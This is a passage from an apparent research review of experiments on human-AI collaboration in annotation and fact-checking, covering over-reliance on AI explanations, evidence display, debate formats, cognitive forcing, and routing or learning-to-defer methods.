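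In some tasks, little of the disagreement between annotators is noise. He and colleagues asked people for their own reading of each tweet, and those readings differed widely even without explanations. If someone rates a tweet "negative" because GPT-4o's explanation made that seem reasonable, the label no longer reflects that person's own reading. The same applies to the minority views on hateful speech in HateXplain.

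Whether copying the model helps also depends on how many people label each item. Suppose annotators each label 70% of posts correctly, make their mistakes independently, and can see the labels of a model that is 80% accurate. A single annotator gains ten points by copying the model. A majority vote of five independent annotators would be right about 84% of the time, so if all five copy the model, accuracy falls by about four points. The vote corrects individual mistakes only when people make different ones. Real annotators share some mistakes, so the loss would usually be smaller, but a project that pays five people to label each item and shows them all the same suggestion may get only one independent opinion.

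A project can use a small set of independent labels to tell which case it is in. He and colleagues recommend labelling 50 to 100 items by hand before starting and keeping those labels hidden during the work. With 100 items, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is small enough to reveal a badly inflated score but too large to confirm a gain of two or three points.

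If a project has labelled some items both with and without suggestions, it is more efficient for a qualified person to judge only the items whose labels differ, without knowing which labels were made with suggestions. For a yes-or-no label such as "basing decisions on data", the suggestions improved accuracy if more than half of the changes were correct. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, this would require rereading at least 15 quotations for this label.

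## Fact-checking experiments that vary what the rater is shown

A language model's explanation usually combines facts about the item with an argument for a label. Fact-checking makes the two easier to separate, because researchers can show people a passage about a claim without saying whether the passage supports it.

### Passages compared with explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared how well people checked claims with different kinds of help, using GPT-3.5, now an old model. Eighty crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, each judged 20 claims that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant. A third saw the claim with a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5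 had written from those paragraphs.

People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so both kinds of help produced augmentation but neither produced complementarity.

The two kinds of help had different effects when GPT-3.5 was wrong:

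| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

People were less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself, a clue that is missing when the explanation is consistent. In one self-contradictory explanation, GPT-3.5 called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes's death and burial false while describing facts that agreed with it.

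Si and colleagues conclude that showing people the explanation as well as the passages brings no benefit. But the averages calculated from the table are about 76% for the group that saw both and three points lower for the group that saw only the passages. With 16 people per group, the margin of error is eight or nine points either way, so a modest benefit remains possible.

### A fact-checker in five steps

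Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger comparison, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

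The researchers then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check such sentences in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects short quotes from the search results.
4. It writes a brief explanation for each claim, citing the quotes, and rates the claim.
5. It rates the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

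For a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, the quotes might give an adult's daily requirement (40 mg) and the amount in 100 g of strawberries (58.8 mg). Software checks that every quote appears word for word in the search results, so the model cannot have invented it, though it can be irrelevant or come from a poor source. The explanations may still contain invented claims.

The researchers calculated the model's confidence from 50 runs per sentence, of which about 33 were usable on average. If the model rates a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 usable runs, the verdict is "accurate" and the confidence is 0.61. Because there are only two possible verdicts, confidence cannot fall below 0.5.

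### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 crowd workers rated the same sentences without its help, though they could search the web. Their majority verdict was right on 80.6%.

Jain and colleagues then combined the two sets of labels by routing. They kept the AI's label when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority human label. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, significantly higher than the AI alone (p = 0.012). The rule sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The routing formula gives the gain:

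(280 / 1,918) × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.016

This is 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 sentences. It is complementarity, although none of these people saw the AI's output.

The rule left about 125 of the AI's mistakes uncorrected because they were among the 1,638 sentences on which the AI was more confident. Even perfect human labels on the other 280 would have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%.

The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to overstate it. However, routing beat the AI at a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the gain does not depend on one particular threshold. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, later looked for complementarity on a wider range of tasks.

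### Ten versions of the screen

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. It was uncertain whether they would benefit, because the AI was less accurate than people on these sentences. There were ten separate groups. One worked unaided, another saw the search results, and a third saw the search results and the selected quotes, which the researchers call evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, from the verdict alone to everything at once. The last group saw arguments for both verdicts. Every group with help also saw warnings that the AI could be wrong.

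These are some of the results for the 280 sentences:

| What people saw | Accuracy of individual ratings |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% |

The paper gives the accuracy of unaided people as 67.3% in its statistical results but 69.3% in a caption. The 67.3% figure is consistent with the breakdown by whether the AI was right. It is lower than the first wave's 71.3% partly because it is based on individual ratings instead of a majority vote.

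Showing people the quotes the AI had picked out as evidence was the only form of help that made them significantly more accurate than working unaided (p = 0.023). Search results alone took the longest to use and made little difference to accuracy, so the AI seems to have helped by picking out the relevant quotes.

The result is less secure than the p-value suggests. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group and report no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one p-value this low. When they repeated the comparison with a bonus for accurate work, people scored 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without, a difference that was not significant.

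In the second wave, people shown evidence did significantly better than those shown the verdict with a confidence score and those shown arguments for both verdicts, but not significantly better than any other group that got help. The results therefore also don't establish that adding reasoning to the evidence removes the evidence's benefit.

### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

The AI was right about roughly 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong about the other 111. The difference between evidence and argument is larger when the results are split by whether the AI was right. The figures in the last row are estimates based on the paper's regression results.

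| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | about 88% | about 43% |

Showing raters evidence raised their accuracy by eight points when the AI was right (p = 0.009) and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. Showing them reasoning with a verdict raised accuracy more when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate than they were unaided when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

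These results separate the effect of information about the sentence from the effect of an argument for a verdict. The separation is imperfect because the quotes came from a run that had reached the AI's verdict, and the model may have favoured quotes that supported it. Even so, people shown the quotes did no worse than unaided people when that verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes have found sound evidence and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case a rater who sees only the evidence can still draw the right one.

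An incorrect AI verdict seems to reduce people's accuracy less when it is shown without reasons. The drop in accuracy was not significant for people who saw only the verdict. This fits Lane and colleagues' finding that evaluators followed GPT-4's recommendations more often when the recommendations included a rationale.

The advantage of evidence also depends on routing, which selects sentences the AI often gets wrong. If people responded to each kind of help as they did here, reasoning with a verdict would be the best choice only in a narrow range, when the AI was right on about 72% to 77% of the sentences. Below that range, evidence would do better, and above it, the AI alone would do better than people with either kind of help. The paper's other results are broadly consistent with this. Some of the fuller forms of help did better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident,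 but using them there did not improve on routing with a single form of help.

### Two opposed arguments

Showing people a case for each verdict, a method known as debate, might prevent them from following a one-sided argument. In Jain and colleagues' version, people saw two runs of the fact-checker, one that had rated the sentence accurate and one that had rated it inaccurate. They were less inclined to accept wrong verdicts than with a single explanation, but they also rejected more correct ones, and their average accuracy was no better than without help. This version showed twice as much text as the next longest one, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides, so a better version might be more useful.

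Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they showed people arguments for both verdicts instead of a single explanation. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when GPT-3.5 was wrong but fell from 87% to 73% when it was right. People usually picked the side that seemed more convincing, and false facts generated by GPT-3.5 could strengthen the wrong side. For a false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, one explanation repeated that he ranks third and the other said he ranks fifth, and a reader cannot tell which is right without a source.

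*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a longer exchange worked better. Sixty-eight people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on Covid, judged claims about the disease. They gave an initial answer, then read three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o and could question both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy changed from 61.4% to 60.0%.

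The researchers had the single adviser argue for a randomly chosen answer, so it was wrong about half the time. Their figures imply that people's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 80% of the time, they would score about 75%, which is higher than with debate. Debate therefore looks most useful when the adviser is unreliable.

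Rahman and colleagues also had language models imitate people with various backgrounds and beliefs and judge the claims with the help of debate. These models were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the human judges.

### The headline figure of 91.3%

Jain and colleagues achieved their best accuracy, 91.3%, by combining routing with evidence. The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so they recruited 264 people to rate more sentences, showing them the search results and evidence. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Replacing the AI's labels on those sentences with the majority verdicts adds about 3.5 points to the AI's accuracy of 87.7%.

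The researchers compare 91.3% with the 89.3% that routing achieved using unaided people, but the 89.3% came from the first wave. The extra wave had no unaided group and was open to everyone who had taken part before, so its participants may have done better because they had more practice, not because they saw the evidence.

A third wave allowed a fairer comparison, since it tested unaided people and three kinds of help at the same time:

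| Wave | What people saw | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Accuracy of routing with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nothing from the AI | – | 89.3% |
| Second | nothing from the AI | 67.3% | – |
| Second | evidence | 73.3% | – |
| Extra | evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Third | nothing from the AI | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Third | evidence | no significant change | 90.5% |
| Third | evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

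By the third wave, unaided people were about as accurate as people with evidence had been in the second. Routing with unaided people reached 90.3%, achieving half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, even though the third wave had fewer ratings per sentence. Showing people evidence added almost nothing to that result. People who were shown everything, including the verdict and confidence, gave significantly less accurate individual ratings than unaided people (p = 0.004).

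Practice is a likely reason for the improvement, but some participants had also done fact-checking tasks for other teams, and weaker raters may have dropped out. Individual accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. The size of the improvement in the majority vote is uncertain, because the paper gives 85.8% for the third wave but both 80.6% and 84.7% for the first.

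The case for routing is stronger than the case for showing raters the AI's evidence. Routing beat the AI alone in every group with a reported majority vote, whatever help the raters had, although all the groups worked on the same sentences. Support for an additional benefit from evidence comes mainly from the second wave, and the benefit disappeared once people were better at the task. A company that employs experienced fact-checkers might gain from routing but not from showing them the AI's evidence.

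### Evidence and explanations in newer experiments

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found that explanations made people miss more errors. The 162 participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation research. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. People could consult the full article, three relevant paragraphs or an explanation from a language model. The table's two middle columns are estimates based on the reported averages.

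| What people could consult | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | about 91% | about 74% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | about 84% | about 81% | 33 |
| Explanation | 80.8% | about 98% | about 40% | 25 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08), but people with explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups. By the calculation above for the routed sentences, explanations would lead to higher overall accuracy than the three paragraphs if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. The threshold for Si and colleagues' experiment is about 70%.

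The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that an honest checker would do. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Participants who saw explanations also could not read the article. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people tended to do worse with three paragraphs than with the full text, possibly because the paragraphs left out information they needed.

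Explanations may do less harm when people can also easily check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on eight claims, along with two documents they could open on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People chose to use a wrong verdict 39% of the time when they saw reasons for it and 36% of the time when they saw no explanation, not a significant difference. However, they were choosing between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so the experiment did not measure the accuracy of final labels.

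In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. People concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question. In the main experiment, explanations seem to have replaced some of the document reading. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one.

Many chatbots put their sources behind links, where people are less likely to read them. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which people opened a linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an AI's answers but still accepted some wrong ones.

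## Experiments on effort, incentives and the order of information

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers could only guess why people accepted wrong labels. People may have thought checking wasn't worth the effort, been influenced by the first answer they saw, or checked the label and still missed the mistake. A few experiments have deliberately varied these conditions.

### When checking a label is worth the effort

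*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can accept the model's label with almost no effort, check it, or do the task herself. On this cost-benefit account, she checks the label or does the task when a right answer is worth more to her than the time and concentration it takes.

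Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and each right answer pays 50 cents. Someone who accepts every label earns 40 cents per item on average. Catching and correcting every mistake would raise that to 50 cents, so checking is worth at most ten cents per item. If a right answer pays one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent. An explanation doesn't change these amounts, but it can make checking take less effort.

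Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took as much effort as doing the task. They predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance more when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, and that people would accept fewer wrong answers from the AI when correct answers paid more.

### Five studies with mazes

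To test these predictions, the researchers asked crowd workers which of four exits led out of a maze of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. They simulated a model that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the model's chosen exit. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

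| Study | People | What varied | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | size of maze; answer with or without highlighted path | fewer with the path in the largest mazes; no clear difference in the others |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | highlighted path or written directions | more with written directions |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | how obvious the explanation made a wall crossing | none when the path turned blue after the wall |
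| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer; with or without path | fewer with higher pay; fewer with the path |
| 5 | 76 | difficulty of maze and form of explanation | not reported; the study measured what explanations were worth to people |

These studies use the broader definition of over-reliance, which counts accepting any wrong answer. In the largest mazes of study 1, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The estimated reduction in over-reliance is 1.74, apparently in log-odds, which would equal a fall from 50% to about 15%.

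Study 1 provides weaker evidence that the path's effect depended on difficulty. The path clearly helped in the largest mazes, but it may have helped in easier ones too. For the smallest mazes, the estimated effect was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the largest mazes. For the medium mazes, the estimate was about half as large as for the largest, and its margin of error also included zero.

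The second study tested more directly the effect of the effort needed to check an answer. The written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path as the highlighting, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. People given written directions accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the group with written directions after the others, so differences between the groups could have contributed to this result.

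In the third study, none of the 15 people who saw the path turn blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people reject a label when its mistake is obvious, but the design would be of little use in practice because software that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the answer without a person.

Study 4 used new participants and confirmed that the path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes. Each person earned one cent per right answer on half of the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate, so at the lower rate they must have accepted some that they were able to catch.

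In the fifth study, people chose between earning 100 credits and seeing only the model's answer, or earning fewer credits and also seeing an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to measure how much each person valued an explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They valued explanations most where, according to the account, explanations save the most effort.

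Mazes are unlike most labelling tasks, and Vasconcelos and colleagues had less success with text. Before the maze studies, they registered two experiments in which people answered questions about one or five Wikipedia paragraphs, with the model's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no sign of a large effect and stopped early, and they did not report the figures.

Their explanation is that five paragraphs were still easy to skim. In the second experiment, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the longer text and no highlighting said they had skimmed, scanned or searched it. The explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the results. If researchers can decide afterwards that a task was too easy, they can fit this explanation to almost any result. A proper test on labelling would first measure how long people take to check each item with and without the model's explanation,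 and then predict where over-reliance should decrease.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation produces complementarity only to the extent that it helps a person verify the model's answer. For example, a large maze takes a long time to solve, but a proposed path takes only a moment to check. For a single decision, they consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

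An explanation that people can verify could make even a poor model useful. In Fok and Weld's example, a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right 10% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If she can always tell when the model is right, she accepts those answers and labels the rest herself:

joint accuracy = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

This calculation assumes she is as accurate on the images the model gets wrong as on the rest. If she and the model tend to make mistakes on the same images, the gain is smaller.

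Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the model's label. The human-AI pair achieved complementarity in all five cases where they judged verification possible, and in three of the other 24. In those three, two of which come from Bansal and colleagues, people did as well with only the label and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

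The maze studies fit the argument well, because a path through a wall is plainly wrong. But such a path shows only that the model has not justified its answer, and the person still has to find the right exit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues' abandoned experiments on Wikipedia questions fit Fok and Weld's argument less well. Fok and Weld give a highlighted sentence from a trusted source, such as one stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, as one example of an explanation that people can verify. The Wikipedia experiments used almost exactly this kind of explanation, and it had no large effect. They were too small to refute the argument, but they suggest that an explanation has to make the answer easier to verify than it already was. A reader who can find the sentence by skimming gains little from seeing it highlighted.

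In many labelling tasks, annotators can verify even less. Fok and Weld draw on research into human groups, where a member with the right answer can usually persuade the others if they can recognise it as correct. This works for mathematical puzzles but not for matters of judgement. Annotators can use highlighted words to check that a post contains an insult, but not to settle whether it is hateful when competent annotators disagree about what counts as hateful.

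### Asking people to think before they see the label

Another approach is to make it harder to accept a label without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 crowd workers. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then a replacement from a second list. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph.

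Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, either with or without a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised, along with the carbohydrate savings and similarity in flavour of four possible replacements. Three other designs delayed this information:

- **Decide first.** People chose an ingredient and a replacement, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
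- **Wait.** People saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.
- **Ask.** People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table combines the designs with and without a delay. The second row contains estimates based on the reported averages.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Decide first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
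| Accuracy when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

The delayed designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points, but people still did much worse on meals with wrong suggestions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because the designs also made people reject more correct suggestions. With both approaches, people using the AI were more accurate overall than people without it, but not more accurate than the AI alone, which would have scored 75%.

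Deciding first was not significantly better than waiting or asking, although Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they committed to an answer before seeing the model's. In the design with a button, some people may have looked at fewer suggestions, which would reduce over-reliance without making anyone think harder about the explanations. The experiment also had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so the delays may have led people to study the photograph more carefully without improving their use of the explanations.

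On a five-point scale, people rated the delayed designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also said they trusted them less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these differences was significant. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. They conclude that people who score high on it benefited more from the delays. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on the combined choice of ingredient and replacement rose significantly only among high scorers, from 2% to 11%. But both groups became better at catching the AI's basic mistake, with accuracy on the ingredient alone rising by 21 points among high scorers and 17 points among low scorers.

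Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret such delays as making it less worthwhile to accept a suggestion without thinking. A 30-second wait removes much of the time that saves. A website would have to pay for the wait on every item, including the many that the model gets right.

### The work of entering a correction

Annotators who reject a label often have to do extra work, because they must then supply the correct one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 crowd workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table from a report and a suggested figure attributed to an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, and experts had supplied the reference labels.

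Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. Beck and colleagues scored only people's answers on the last seven tables, where three suggestions were right and four wrong. They also randomised whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of 75 pence.

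People who had to enter corrections rejected fewer suggestions than people who only had to mark a figure as wrong, as the cost-benefit account would predict. They accepted more wrong figures but also more right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%, p = 0.028), though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Four of the seven figures were wrong, so accuracy could hold steady only if the rate of rejecting correct figures fell by at least a third more than the rate of rejecting wrong ones. Having to enter a correction may have prevented some careless rejections, because a person who looks for a better figure and can't find one may realise that the suggestion was right. For projects that want to avoid discouraging corrections, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of annotators judge the labels and another correct them. These results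 suggest that this would produce more corrections but not necessarily more accurate labels.

Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong had no measurable effect on how people handled the other seven. People may have judged each table separately, or three examples may have been too few to change the opinions of AI they already had.

The bonus made no difference either, although higher pay did in the maze studies. But the payments are hardly comparable, because an annotator with an average chance of finishing in the top 10% could expect a bonus of 7.5 pence for the whole task, while each right answer in the better-paid mazes earned 50 cents.

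Lack of knowledge also limited how much annotators could gain by trying harder. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. The cost-benefit account concerns whether people make the effort to check, but some of these annotators probably checked and still did not know the answer.

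### Sceptical annotators

Beck and colleagues' most prominent finding is that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Some demographic differences were also significant. For example, men were more accurate than women, and people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than younger adults.

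The advantage of sceptics may depend on how often the suggestions were wrong. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone who rejected all of them would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted them all. If the model had been right 80% of the time, people inclined to reject its suggestions would have rejected more correct labels and caught fewer mistakes, so the sceptics might have done worse than the enthusiasts. A project that selects sceptical annotators because of this finding could therefore lose accuracy if its model is good.

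Beck and colleagues counted an answer as right if the annotator correctly judged the suggestion, even if she couldn't supply the right figure. All the annotators saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made them more accurate than they would have been alone.

### Where the cost-benefit account stops predicting

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found more over-reliance with explanations that seemed to make a model easier to understand. Their 274 participants identified the species of 12 birds, with a reference photograph for each species. For each bird, they gave their own answer, saw the model's label and then gave a final answer. The model labelled seven of the 12 birds correctly.

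One group saw only the model's label. A second also saw the image with highlighting on the regions that had influenced the model, a third saw two similar photographs from the training data, and a fourth saw those photographs with highlighting. Everyone answered before seeing the label, so the last column of the table can use the narrower definition of over-reliance.

| What people saw | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers corrected when the model was right | Right first answers abandoned when the model was wrong |
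|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 11.2% |
| Label and highlighting | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 16.3% |
| Label and similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 20.7% |
| Label and highlighted similar photographs | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 27.3% |

On average, all four groups achieved complementarity, including the one without explanations, and no kind of explanation improved on the label alone. People who saw similar photographs followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. If the groups were about equal in size, the 16-point rise in over-reliance with highlighted photographs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise of nearly ten points with plain photographs is borderline. Casolin and colleagues planned the study as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

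In a second task, people predicted the model's label for new photographs from the explanation alone. Similar photographs appeared to help, which Casolin and colleagues take as a sign that they made the model easier to understand. The explanations that seemed easier to understand were associated with more over-reliance, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that explanations that take less effort to understand would reduce it.

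A person can check a maze answer by following the path, since a wrong path will lead to a wall. With birds, a person can see from two similar photographs why the model chose a species without learning whether the choice was right. Comparing photographs carefully may even make a wrong label more convincing, as seems to have happened with the bees in Chiaburu and colleagues' experiment.

The cost-benefit account explains over-reliance as a decision not to check, so its remedies are to make checking easier and offer better rewards. Neither would help a person who has compared the photographs and found them convincing. She needs information that distinguishes the two species, such as a marking that only one of them has. Deciding first did not prevent this kind of mistake either, since the participants had committed to an answer before they saw the label.

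## Experiments on dividing cases between people and models

Routing removes the risk that people will give up right answers for the model's wrong ones, because they label their share of the items without seeing the model's labels. But the router, the rule that divides the items between people and the model, has to identify the items that people label more accurately. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) call routing "triage-based cooperation" in *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models*. They point out that it requires accurate estimates of what people and the model can each do, and that people's abilities are harder to model.

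### Choosing a threshold

A website could set up a router based on the model's confidence in three steps:

1. Run the model on posts that already have reference labels, and compare its confidence with its accuracy. If labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, replace 0.9 with 0.75. This is calibration.
2. Have people label a separate, held-out set of posts without seeing the model's labels. Find the threshold that would have produced the most correct labels if people had handled every post below it.
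3. On new posts, keep the model's label when its confidence is above the threshold and send the rest to people.

Suppose the held-out set has 1,000 posts, of which the model labels 800 correctly and people label 700 correctly:

| Model's confidence | Posts | Model right | People right | Gain from using people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 66 | 68 | +2 |
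| 0.7 to 0.8 | 150 | 113 | 105 | −8 |
| above 0.8 | 650 | 571 | 462 | −109 |

The best threshold is 0.7, which raises accuracy from 80.0% to 81.7%. As with Jain and colleagues' fact-checking router, the gain on new posts is probably smaller, because the website chose the threshold using the same 1,000 posts on which the gain was measured.

Calibration has little effect here because it changes the confidence scores but keeps the posts in the same order, so a threshold chosen in this way would select nearly the same posts without it. Calibration becomes important when a router compares the model's confidence with a person's, or when a website has no human labels for testing and must choose a threshold by judgement.

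### Training the router on people's mistakes

A confidence threshold treats all posts with the same confidence alike. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.65 on a post full of local slang and on another about an obscure foreign dispute. If annotators label 90% of the slang posts correctly but only 50% of the posts about foreign disputes, only the slang post should go to them, but a threshold would send them both posts or neither.

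Learning to defer is a method of training a router that can. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the fewest errors result from sending an item x to the person whenever

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model's best label is right | x)

A simple threshold replaces the left side with a constant. To estimate it for each item, the router needs examples of the person's labels as well as the correct ones. Mozannar and Sontag train a single network with one output for each category and an extra output for "defer". The outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, and training reduces this quantity over all the examples:

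loss = −log p(correct label) − [person right] × log p(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the person labelled that example correctly and 0 otherwise. The network can always reduce the loss by giving more probability to the correct label, but giving more probability to deferring reduces it only when she was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss produces the optimal rule above if the network can represent any function of the item. A real network with limited training data only approximates the rule.

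The method also lets the model specialise. A simple model may be unable to learn every kind of item, and it wastes capacity if it learns those the person will handle anyway. In a simulation with two groups of items, the person was as accurate as possible on one group and the model could only draw a straight boundary between categories. Mozannar and Sontag's best version of the method gave no weight to learning the labels of examples the person got right. It scored 6.4 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1) than a router that used separately trained estimates of the model's and the person's accuracy.

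Gains were smaller in a more realistic test with photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person by drawing labels at random from those of real crowd workers, and this simulated person was 95.2% accurate. The router with separate estimates scored 95.1%, and learning to defer scored 96.3%. However, learning to defer sent 48% of the photographs to the person, more than twice the other router's 21%.

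On 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the advantage of learning to defer over the router with separate estimates almost disappeared. The researchers simulated an annotator who made more mistakes on tweets that a language program identified as African-American English. The classifier alone was right on about 89.5% of tweets, the router with separate estimates on 92.4%, and learning to defer on 92.9%. Both routers achieved most of the gain possible with full knowledge of the annotator's error rates.

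The same experiment showed that routing can lead to less equal treatment of groups than using the annotator or the classifier alone. An annotator who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet flagged harmless tweets at rates that differed by 3 percentage points between the two kinds. The difference was 23 points for the classifier, and 45 when the router with separate estimates divided the tweets between them.

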